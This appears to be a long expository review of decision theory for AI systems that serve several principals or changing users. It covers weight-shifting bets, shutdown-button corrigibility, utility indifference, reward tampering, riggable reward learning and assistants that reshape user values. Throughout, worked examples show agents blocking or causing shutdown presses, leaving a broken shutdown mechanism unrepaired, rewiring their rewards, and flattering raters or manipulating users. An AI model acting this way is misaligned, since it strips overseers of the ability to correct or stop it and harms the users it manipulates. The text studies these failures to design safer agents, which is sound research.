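The arithmetic is the same as in Bayesian updating, where the probability of a hypothesis is multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. Critch and Russell use this resemblance in their proof by imagining a hidden coin, tossed before the robot starts. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. If it lands tails, the same is true of Bob. A robot that tries to maximize whichever utility counts, without seeing the coin, will behave as the theorem requires, and its probability for heads will always equal Alice's weight. This is state augmentation again, except that the agent can't observe the added part of the state.

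But the coin is imaginary. Once the robot has seen a red cake, it has no uncertainty left, and the 0.9 is the weight it gives Alice's share. Critch calls the coin a fiction that ties "is" to "ought", since it links how the world works to whose wishes should prevail. He speculates that a person who combined several outlooks this way might experience the updating as finding the answer to a moral question.

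The robot also has to use each principal's own beliefs when it estimates how much an action will help that principal. This makes no difference in the cake example, because seeing the cake's color removes all the relevant uncertainty. But if Alice and Bob disagreed about whether a medicine works, the robot would estimate its value to Alice using her beliefs and its value to Bob using his.

When the principals have the same beliefs and differ only in what they want, each observation multiplies all their weights by the same number. The ratios between the weights never change, so the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

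### Losing standing for being wrong

Alice and Bob agree to the bet in advance, but afterwards one of them gets nothing. Bob had as good a claim to the cake as Alice, and he lost it only because he made a bad prediction about a color that neither of them cares about. Over a long series of decisions, a principal can lose almost all influence in this way. Critch told Filan (2020) in a podcast interview that he doesn't regard the theorem as a recommendation. He thinks many of its consequences are bad, and he worries that people will agree to such a system because of their own false beliefs and then lose a little more influence at every step.

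The bet also lowers the total value the two people get from the cake. Whatever the color, the winner gets 30 and the loser gets 0, while an even split gives a total of 40. The total falls because half a cake is worth more than half as much as a whole one. If half a cake were worth exactly 15, the bet would only move value from one person to the other.

The case against the bet is stronger if the robot knows more than its owners do. Suppose it has good evidence that the chance of a red cake is 50%. It then expects the bet to be worth 15 to each owner and the split to be worth 20, so it would be carrying out the worse policy for both. If it knows that the cake is red, it also knows that Bob will give up his half and get nothing in return.

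A defender can reply that Alice and Bob would sign even if they foresaw all this. They can work out that the total will be 30 instead of 40, but each expects the other to bear the loss. Critch argues that unless principals accept shifting weights, they leave mutual gains unused when they choose the policy. He also has a practical reason to care about those gains, since two countries that can't agree on a policy for a shared AI system may race to build rival ones, leaving each less time to make its own system safe.

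This reply shows that the principals would consent to the bet, but not that the bet is good for them. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that a unanimous preference is less persuasive when the people who share it can't all be right. They count a deal as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and there is some single belief under which everyone would still prefer it. The cake bet fails this test because Alice gains from it only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob gains only if it is below 1/3.

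Many deals between people who disagree pass this test. In one of their examples, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is willing to put up $1 million for half of a possible $10 million. Both would still want the deal if they shared Agnes's 90%, because its purpose is to move the risk to someone who can bear it. In *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues propose a different test, which a deal passes only if everyone prefers it no matter whose beliefs are used. The cake bet fails this test too, because by Alice's beliefs Bob is exchanging 20 for an expected 3.

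Both tests assume that a belief can be mistaken in a way that a taste can't. Some decision theorists treat probabilities only as a way to describe a person's choices, so they see no difference between betting on the color of a cake and swapping an apple for a banana. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent but find it of little practical help, because people criticize one another's probabilities and ask experts for better ones.

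The robot in the objection could tell Alice and Bob what it knows. If they believed it, they would agree about the cake, their weights would stay equal, and the robot would split the cake. The bet would then cover only the disagreement remaining after everyone had shared their evidence. Critch and Russell's theorem assumes that the principals have already reached this stage, where each knows exactly what the others believe and still doesn't want to change their mind.

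The economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior beliefs can't go on disagreeing once their current opinions are common knowledge. Critch told Filan that neither condition is realistic, because people come from different backgrounds and because a longer conversation nearly always turns up some misunderstanding about what the disagreement was. This is awkward for his own theorem, which assumes that the principals' opinions are common knowledge. If he is right, the principals will usually be betting on differences that more talking could have removed.

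A designer could also set a minimum weight for each person. If the minimum were 0.35, the robot would always split the cake, and neither person would lose out for a bad prediction. But each person would then expect 20 instead of 27, which might not be enough to persuade them to share a robot. Critch describes this as a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, and says he has no formula for the right balance.

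### Reporting beliefs honestly

The robot has to learn what its principals believe, and Critch lists honest reporting among the problems he hasn't solved. A NIPS 2018 referee for the follow-up paper was more optimistic, and thought the rule removed the incentive to cheat because a principal does better when their model predicts the observations well.

The cake example shows otherwise. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice reports her beliefs honestly, but Bob claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is green, his weight becomes 0.83 and he gets all of it. If it is red, his weight becomes 0.36 instead of 0.1 and he gets half. By his real beliefs, this is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29.

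| What they report | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 27 | 27 |
| Alice honest, Bob claims 50% | 18 | 29 |
| Alice claims 50%, Bob honest | 29 | 18 |
| Both claim 50% | 20 | 20 |

If these are the only two reports available, each does better by lying, whatever the other does. When both lie, the robot always splits the cake and they lose what they hoped to gain from the bet. (This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma.)

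### A walk across a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built an agent that follows the theorem and tested it on a small grid representing a frozen lake. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice makes 20% of moves go wrong.

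In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent began by heading for goal 2, but each successful step multiplied the second principal's weight by 0.8 and left the first principal's weight unchanged. After eight steps, the second principal's weight had fallen to about 17% of its starting value relative to the first's, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move went wrong. The first principal had given this a probability of zero, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Being certain is therefore very risky under this rule. If the first principal had allowed even a 1% chance of slipping, one slip would have cut their weight to a twentieth of its former value relative to the second's, and later successes could have built it up again.

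Desai and colleagues also estimated how well the losing principal would have expected to do at each step. They ran 100 simulations from each position, assuming that principal's beliefs about the world were true. In the first run, the second principal would have expected to do well until the agent turned, when the estimate fell sharply. In the second run, the first principal would have given up hope after one move.

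A principal would be most tempted to withdraw at these points. The agent is dynamically consistent, since it carries out the policy that both principals approved at the start. But the loser would now do better by renegotiating, and Critch and Russell accept that the gains from such a contract depend on the principals' willingness to uphold it after their bets are settled. Strotz's official needed a binding commitment because later governments would have different preferences, whereas the loser here may have the same preferences as before and need binding only because they lost the bet.

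The experiment confirms that the theorem can be applied on a small scale, but it involved no real people. Another NIPS referee doubted that human principals would insist on Pareto optimality, because people often seem to choose a fair arrangement over an efficient one that treats them unfairly. According to Critch, a few researchers in separate groups were interested by late 2020, but nobody had produced substantial follow-up work.

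## A shutdown button that switches the agent's goal

Unlike the cake-dividing robot, which can't choose the cakes' color, many agents can influence the event that changes their weights, such as the press of a shutdown button. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for an agent that pursues one goal until its programmers press the button, and then switches to the goal of shutting down safely. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with people who try to correct it. They studied the button as a simple case of the problem of correction, and didn't expect anyone to install it in a real system.

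In their model, the agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. Its utility function has two parts:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

The normal goal, $U_N$, has weight 1 and the shutdown goal, $U_S$, has weight 0 until somebody presses the button, which swaps the weights. If the state records the press, the combined goal, $U$, is a single fixed function, and an agent that maximizes it is dynamically consistent.

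Whether the button is pressed depends partly on the agent's first action, so the agent can try to end up with whichever goal would give it the higher score. It couldn't do this if the goal changed on a fixed date, such as a birthday.

### Blocking and causing a press

In a constructed example, the agent gets a reward of 10 under the normal goal and 4 under the shutdown goal. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 0.5. It can also block the button or ensure that it is pressed, and either action reduces its reward by 1.

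| Scores | Leave it alone | Block it | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal 10, shutdown 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| The same, plus a payment of 6 on a press | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Normal 4, shutdown 10 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| The same, minus a charge of 6 on a press | 4 | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and blocking it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent blocks it. The agent would leave the button alone only if the chance of a press were below one in six. The compensating reward of 6 makes the outcome worth 10 whether or not the button is pressed, so blocking would only lose the agent a point. If the two scores are swapped, the agent gains from a press and gives up some reward to cause one, unless a penalty of 6 cancels the gain.

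Soares and colleagues prove the general version. If the score for shutting down is low enough, the agent will accept a loss to prevent a press, and if it is high enough, the agent will accept a loss to cause one. Scoring shutdown at 400 instead of 4 wouldn't change how the shutdown goal ranks the agent's options. The number matters only for trades across the breakpoint, like the scale of each phase in the ventilator example. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that these results follow from ordinary expected utility maximization, not from anything special about shutdown.

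The compensating reward doesn't have to be exact if interfering with the button reduces the agent's reward. If interfering reduces it by 1, any compensating reward between 4 and 8 stops the agent from blocking or causing a press. If interfering reduces it by 0.1, the range shrinks to between 5.8 and 6.2.

An agent that wants its shutdown button pressed but can't reach it might do something harmful to get its programmers to press it. Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), consider this problem less serious than it looks and recommend building shutdown-seeking agents on purpose. They argue that an agent that escaped human control and got hold of its button would press it, which would also warn people how capable it had become. This argument works less well for an agent that can't reach its button, which is the case that raises the worry about harmful behavior.

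### A payment that adjusts itself

The compensating reward has to change with the agent's prospects. If it stays at 6 and the agent finds a way to make the normal goal yield 20, blocking the button is worth 19 and leaving it alone is worth only 15.

The idea of making an agent indifferent comes from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against humanity. The threat alone gives the AI a reason to seize the detonator or control the guard. Soares and colleagues' version of indifference recalculates the payment for each first action $a$:

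$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

An agent with this reward term provably obeys the shutdown goal after a press. Until then, it won't accept even slightly worse results on its normal goal to make a press more or less likely.

The payment also removes any reason to keep the button working. Suppose the mechanism in the constructed example is broken, so that a press would leave heavy machinery running, which the shutdown goal scores at −100. Repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1. If the agent leaves the mechanism broken, the payment rises to 110 and the total is 10 with or without a press. If it makes the repair, the payment is 6 and the total is 9.9. So the agent leaves it broken, and Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however small the loss from repairing it and however bad the failure. The same applies when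 the agent writes new software or builds other agents. The payment subtracts the value of the shutdown goal, which cancels the only part of $U$ that could give the agent a reason to make shutdown work. A wiki article, also called *Utility indifference*, offers a rule of thumb for avoiding this: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

A constant bonus of 6 would preserve the motive to repair, because a broken mechanism would lower the expected total to −42. But if repairing it reduced the total by 2 and blocking the button reduced it by only 1, the agent would block the button instead. Anything that makes the agent care what happens after a press can also make it want to avoid the press. Designers also can't simply require the agent to keep the button working no matter what, because it might then use up valuable resources checking the button repeatedly.

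Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show another defect. The normal goal gives 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so an agent that only watches expects 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the normal goal's expected value given no press is 10. The compensating reward guarantees the same 10 after a press, so the agent builds the arm. It acts as if arranging a press after bad news could prevent the bad news. Soares and colleagues suggest that basing the compensating reward on what would have happened without the press might fix this, but they consider the agent's lack of motive to make repairs a harder problem.

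Two later papers add practical limits. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a compensating reward equal to the score the agent expects once it has reached the button. The agent will still avoid the button if it foresees a better score on another route. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that the compensating reward can't cancel a motive that is already part of the normal goal. A factory agent would have a reason to press or disable the button if doing so helped it produce more cars. The paper recommends making interference with the button use up physical resources that the agent could otherwise use to make cars, although a clever attacker might still create conditions that reward interference.

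### Today's goal or the goal then in force

The two-part function judges the future by whichever goal will be in force. A designer could instead make the agent judge the whole future by the goal it has now. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare these two designs for agents that can alter their own reward functions. At step $k$, the agents maximize the expected value of, respectively,

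$$\sum_{t>k} R_t(s_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R_k(s_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward function in force at step $t$. An agent of the first design has a reason to install a reward function that is easy to satisfy. An agent of the second has no use for an easy function tomorrow, because it scores tomorrow by today's function.

The second design still does not specify whether the agent expects its later self to follow a different goal. In the button case, suppose the normal goal assigns shutdown a value of 0.

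| How the agent judges the future | Leave it alone | Block it | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal then in force | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| By today's goal, expecting the change | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| By today's goal, ignoring the change | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The agent that expects the change blocks the button to protect its current goal. The agent that ignores the change plans as if it will always pursue the normal goal, so it has no reason to block the button. If the normal goal yields 4 and the shutdown goal yields 10, the agent in the top row causes the button to be pressed, the middle agent still blocks it, and the bottom agent still leaves it alone.

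Everitt and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The function is corrected if the agent walks past the user, and the agent can also change the rewards by stepping on switches. If the agent evaluates each step by the reward function in force at that time, its best policy is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything. If it evaluates future steps by its current function and accounts for future changes, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it uses its current function but ignores possible changes, it doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

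Strotz considered it a mistake for people not to foresee their own changes of mind, but here the mistake makes the agent easier to correct. Still, an agent that ignores future changes may spend several steps moving rocks into the goal area, then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents or to repair a broken button. It wouldn't build the arm in the coin example, though, because it counts tails as 0 whether or not a press follows.

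Everitt and colleagues' result for this agent assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's behavior, and that it scores states of the world, not later reward functions. The first assumption fails if others can see the reward function. An agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

### When an agent can steer what it learns

A press can also be seen as a message that tells the agent which goal is right. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give two conditions for such a message to count as learning. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy can't change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over what it might learn. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and everything the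 agent sees or does is merely evidence about those facts:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the agent's complete history, $R$ is a reward function and $\mu$ is a possible environment. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about $\mu$, but cannot change the link from $\mu$ to $R$.

In their example, a child will take up whichever career one parent recommends. Being a banker scores 10 by the banker's reward function, and being a doctor scores 1 by the doctor's. If the child knows that the parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely, each parent will say "banker" with probability one half. The process is then unriggable, but when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still decides the career.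 If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

Riggable processes can lead to absurd choices. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points instead of 1, even though asking her is worse by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to such a choice under some relabeling of its reward functions, and that unriggable processes never do.

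Unriggable processes can still go wrong. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to try to win with that side. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal, so that it is supposed to want the other side to win. Each color still has a one-half chance of being the side it should want to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

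They also trained simple agents on a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent learned not to ask. While it stayed uncertain, it gave the banker's reward function a weight of one half, so going straight for the money scored 4.9 under its own weighting but −0.1 under the doctor's function. An agent with an uninfluenceable version of the process fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

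The shutdown button in the constructed example is riggable, since blocking it raises the probability of the normal goal from 0.5 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable. They propose making the goal depend on what people would have said if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Blocking the button then can't change the agent's goal and only loses the agent a point. But Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent may ignore an actual correction if nobody would have made it under the harmless policy. This is a serious drawback for a shutdown button, which people are most likely to press because of something the agent has actually done.

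### A press as evidence

Another uninfluenceable design gives the agent one lasting goal, to do what people want, and leaves it uncertain about what that is. Pressing the button then gives the agent evidence that continuing would be bad. This is the idea behind the *off-switch game* of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews the game's conditions.

With a small change to the constructed example, the agent leaves the button alone without any payment. Suppose continuing is equally likely to be worth 20 or 0 to the people in charge, which still averages 10, and shutting down is worth 4. If they press the button exactly when continuing would be worth 0, leaving it alone is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 4 = 12, while blocking it is still worth 9. If they make the right decision only with probability $q$, leaving the button alone is worth $10q + 2$, and the agent blocks it when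 $q$ is below 0.7. At $q = 0.5$, a press gives no information about what people want, and leaving the button alone is worth 7 again.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result for a single exchange in which a person sends the robot a message about their preferences. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its off-switch. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain about their preferences, and uncertainty isn't always enough to prevent this. *The Veto Variable* also notes that an agent with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. If investigation were free in the constructed example, this would be worth 12 − 1 = 11, and the agent would disable the switch unless people were right at least 90% of the time.

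Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty protects only against mistakes about things the agent is unsure of. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction, believing they can complain if it does something alarming. The agent will try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It will also resist being switched off when it starts drugging them, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal.

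Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about asking agents to shut down. He is replying to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent a press. Thorstad answers that nobody has asked this agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. He argues that a request gives an agent evidence of danger, and that an agent that respects people's wishes will also prefer obeying to disobeying. This preference contradicts Thornley's assumption that agents care about what they do to the button only because of its effects. Thorstad concludes that anyone who expects agents to resist shutdown in a catastrophe must also explain why they would care so little about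 an emphatic request.

In the constructed example, an agent that leaves its estimates unchanged after a request stops blocking only if it values obedience at more than 2 points. Whether training would produce this concern for obedience is an empirical question, which neither Thornley's theorem nor Thorstad's reply can settle. Soares and colleagues warn that even if training did, an agent that wants to avoid both shutdown and whatever it counts as disobedience has a motive to look for ways to interfere that it doesn't count as disobedience.

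### Removing the preference

Some recent work tries to remove the motive itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the paper's criteria for corrigibility across a certain class of problems, if the agent maximizes its discounted total reward. In these problems, the agent can shut down and earn zero reward from then on, or rewire its rewards to a constant more than twice as large as any it could normally earn.

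*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves a more encouraging result for a narrower aim, making an agent accept updates to its goal. Its method turns any goal of a basic type into one that makes the agent accept updates and also lets people interrupt an action midway. Under a further condition, the new goal has an optimal policy with no loss in performance. Performance may even improve, because the agent can use resources it would have spent on preventing updates. In the constructed example, the agent that blocks the button ends up with 9 and the compensated agent with 10.

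A different approach drops the assumption that the agent must rank every pair of outcomes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for such incomplete preferences in a game where a robot can block or cause its own shutdown. Thornley's version, which Thorstad discusses, lets an agent prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. An agent that was merely indifferent between running for a shorter or longer time would choose the longer time if it earned one extra coin, but Thornley's agent would still have no preference.

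Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested a training method for this on grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. According to Thorstad, the trained agents chose each available game length almost equally often and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents much less useful when a longer run would do more good. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that chooses each with equal probability averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The first agent still gets the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, which compares it only with the best play for each length. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss is hard to avoid, because an agent that prefers the longer run for its extra coins also has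 a reason to resist shutdown.

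## A user whose values change

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who expects to betray his own ideals. In this version, Pyotr is a nineteenth-century socialist who will inherit vast estates when his father dies. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who farm it, and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. Because he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later, Pyotr has become bourgeois, and when his father dies he asks Anna to cancel the document.

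Parfit thought Anna should refuse. This is puzzling, because the person who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. He argued that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the man Anna made her promise to. The older Pyotr therefore can't release her, just as a son can't release his father from a promise made to his mother.

An AI assistant that serves the same user for many years may end up in Anna's position. Its position is harder than hers because its own behavior may change what the user values.

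### A committee of selves

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post about his book, describes a person as a corporate entity made up of selves with different values. He came to the subject while deciding whether to adopt a child, since he knew that parenthood might change how much he valued his time with friends. In his theory, the present self makes the decision, rather like a chief executive, but has to take the other selves' values into account. It should pick the action $a$ with the largest

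$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_i \alpha_i^s\, U_i^s(a,s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible course of events, including the values the person will hold at each time. $P$ is the present self's estimate of how likely $s$ is after action $a$, $U_i^s$ is how much self $i$ values that course of events, and $\alpha_i^s$ is that self's weight. The formula uses only the present self's beliefs, but it can include the values of every self.

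Pettigrew takes the grounds for the weights from Parfit, who thought that what matters ethically is how closely two selves are connected. A past self can earn weight by making sacrifices that benefit the present self. Shared memories, beliefs and experiences also connect two selves, so distant selves usually count for less. The last ground is shared values, and Pettigrew's example of Aneri shows why he needs it.

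Aneri has to choose whether to become a police officer or a conservation officer. She has never much liked the conformity of police work, but she knows that police training tends to make people value conformity.

| Aneri's choice | Value to past self | Value to present self | Value to future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, the police job scores about 7.3 and conservation scores 6, so Aneri should take a job she dislikes because it will turn her into someone who likes it. By the same arithmetic, learning to like an oppressive society can score higher than making it less oppressive. Pettigrew calls this result monstrous in some cases. He therefore gives less weight to selves whose relevant values differ more from the present self's. Aneri should join the police only if her future self's weight is above one quarter.

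This also limits the influence of fanatical future selves. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects to prefer keeping the money for his children once he retires. In a version with invented numbers, his past and present selves score the commitment at 10 and refusing it at 4. His retired self scores the commitment at 4 and has a fixed weight of 0.2. If the retired self scores refusal at more than 28, refusal has the higher weighted total. Pettigrew replies that as the retired self's values become more extreme, they also move further from his present values, so their weight falls. Halving the weight whenever the distance doubles is enough to make the retired self's influence level off, but if the weight falls more slowly, a sufficiently extreme self still decides the outcome.

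In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) raise an objection about adding up different selves' utilities that applies here too. Such sums assume that a 6 from one self means the same as a 6 from another, which philosophers and economists dispute. If Aneri's values as a police officer were all half as large, she would make the same choices as an officer, but the equal-weights score for joining the police would fall from 7.3 to 4.3, below the score for conservation. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to finding a common scale. As with the ventilator, nobody could discover the right scale from choices within a single phase.

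Even with a common scale, the theory doesn't settle what Anna should do, because it gives each Pyotr a clear but different answer and she has to deal with both. Suppose each Pyotr scores his favored use of the land at 10 and the alternative at 0, and gives his own values a weight of 0.7 and the other Pyotr's 0.3. The young Pyotr then scores giving the land away at 7 and keeping it at 3, while the older Pyotr scores them at 3 and 7. The larger weight moves to whichever Pyotr is deciding, much as the Green Book's schedule restarts with each appraisal.

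### When the assistant can change the user

Carroll and colleagues model the assistant's problem with a *dynamic reward MDP*. The model includes the state of the world, $s$, and the state of the user, $\theta$, which covers whatever affects the user's judgments, including values, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The probability of moving to a new state is $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$, so an action can change the user as well as the world.

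A user in one state can also judge steps that happen while they are in another. A sober person may have firm views about what a bartender should serve them when they are drunk. The designer therefore has to decide which of the user's judgments counts at each step. Scoring each step by the user's values at that moment is the most obvious of several options. The designer still has to choose after adding $\theta$ to the state, because state augmentation works with any of these options.

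In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. A nudge energizes her, and leaving her alone makes her tired again.

| Diana's values | Leave her alone | Nudge her |
|---|---|---|
| When tired | 10 | −100 |
| When energized | −100 | 100 |

When Diana is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she'll be tired and won't want it. The next table applies the paper's eight objectives to five sessions, a number chosen here for illustration. Diana is tired at the start.

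| Objective | How it scores a plan | Always nudge | Never nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each session by her values at the time | 300 | 50 |
| Final reward | Every session by the values she ends up with | 500 | 50 |
| Initial reward | Every session by the values she starts with | −500 | 50 |
| Natural shifts reward | Each session by the values she would have had without the trainer | −500 | 50 |
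| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for plans that leave the course of her values unchanged | Ruled out | 50 |
| Myopic reward | The next session only, by her values at the time | −100 | 10 |
| Privileged reward | Every session by one set of values that the designer considers correct | −500 if tired, 500 if energized | 50 if tired, −500 if energized |
| ParetoUD | Allows only plans that neither Diana considers worse than inaction, then picks one that can't be improved for one Diana without a loss to the other | Ruled out | Allowed |

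Under real-time reward, the first nudge loses 100 and the next four gain 100 each, so the trainer nudges her every time. It does the same under final reward, and under privileged reward if the designer prefers the energized Diana. Under the other objectives it leaves her on the couch. Nudging her only some of the time never beats the better of these two plans.

Many people would welcome a trainer that nudges them. But Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for a second example, in which an AI system can show a man conspiracy theories. He hates the idea at first, but wants more once he has become a conspiracy theorist. The two problems are mathematically identical, so any objective that turns Diana into someone who exercises also turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the right answer is to nudge Diana and leave the man alone, no general rule that uses only the states, actions and rewards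 can get both cases right.

### Motives to influence the user

Real-time reward gives an assistant a motive to make its user easier to please. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come close to this objective, since each click reflects the user's values at that moment. They compare final reward to the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can do well on such ratings by flattering the rater or hiding information. (These comparisons rest on idealized versions of both methods.)

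Suppose Diana gives equal weight to her self at each of the five sessions, and each self judges the whole plan. If the trainer always nudges, one tired self scores the plan at −500 and four energized selves score it at 500, for an average of 300, the same as the real-time score. So equal weights can favor an assistant that reshapes its user. This is closely related to Pettigrew's worry about Aneri, where equal weights favored a career that reshaped her. Nudging wins whenever the energized selves have more than 55% of the weight. If Diana gave most weight to selves like her present one, she would stay on the couch.

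Shortening the period over which the assistant plans helps in some cases. With two sessions, nudging Diana twice scores 0 in real-time reward and leaving her alone scores 20, so influence scores higher only from three sessions on. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of problems with two reward functions, influence always scores higher over a long enough period if it leads to a higher average reward. But a short planning period encourages clickbait, which raises engagement at once and erodes the user's trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

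Under initial reward, the assistant gains nothing by giving the user new values, but it has a reason to preserve the old ones. If the man in the conspiracy example is already a believer when training starts, and later stops believing by chance, the assistant will draw him back in. Retraining it on his current values may not help, because by then he will again ask for conspiracy theories.

Initial reward can also push users away from the values they started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and rates every further step −10, but the assistant keeps him writing because the old Derek would have wanted that. Natural shifts reward leads to the same result, since Derek would have kept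 his ambition if the assistant had done nothing.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid these outcomes by ruling out most of what an assistant could do. In most of the paper's examples, the constrained objective allows only inaction. ParetoUD does allow influence that every version of the user would welcome, which matters for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people. But it blocks a plan if even one reachable version of the user disagrees.

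Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and contain no human data, so they show that each failure can happen but not how often it would. The assistant in these examples knows exactly what the user values in every state and how those values change, which a real assistant would have to learn. The failures occur even with this knowledge, so better measurement alone wouldn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose values change without a theory of how to do it.

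### Assistants that are told or infer the weights

Engineers have made more progress on the narrower problem of acting on the current weights. In 2005, Natarajan and Tadepalli proposed keeping a library of policies. When the weights changed, their agent started from the stored policy that scored best under the new weights and kept learning.

The mining-cart network of Abels and colleagues replaces the library with a single policy that takes the weights as an input. Such a network can forget how to act under old weights while it trains on new ones. To prevent this, training uses each remembered experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn at random from those the agent has already encountered. An agent that has been mining one ore also collects few experiences that would help it mine the other, so the method stores whole episodes with varied outcomes. The cart's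 possible weights fall into seven regions, each with a different best policy. Of the methods tested, only this network both adapted quickly to rare, abrupt changes and reached the best policies when the weights changed regularly.

A user who can state their weights could give them to such a policy directly. When nobody supplies the weights, the agent has to infer them. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to infer the weights from the last few states it has seen (three in their main experiments). One part of the agent produces a probability distribution over possible weights. The agent draws several candidates from it, predicts how well it would do under each, and acts on the candidate with the highest predicted score.

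They tested it on two main tasks. In the queue, an agent that needs food can wait its turn or save energy by cutting in line, which loses points for morality. In the maze, the agent has to reach a goal before a deadline while avoiding hazards and saving energy, and sudden events change the conditions.

| Method | Success in the queue | Success in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred weights | 39.95% | 59.04% |
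| Weights set by a rule for each event | 25.10% | 0.01% |
| Fixed weights | 10.05% | 1.12% |
| Random actions | 17.25% | 0.00% |

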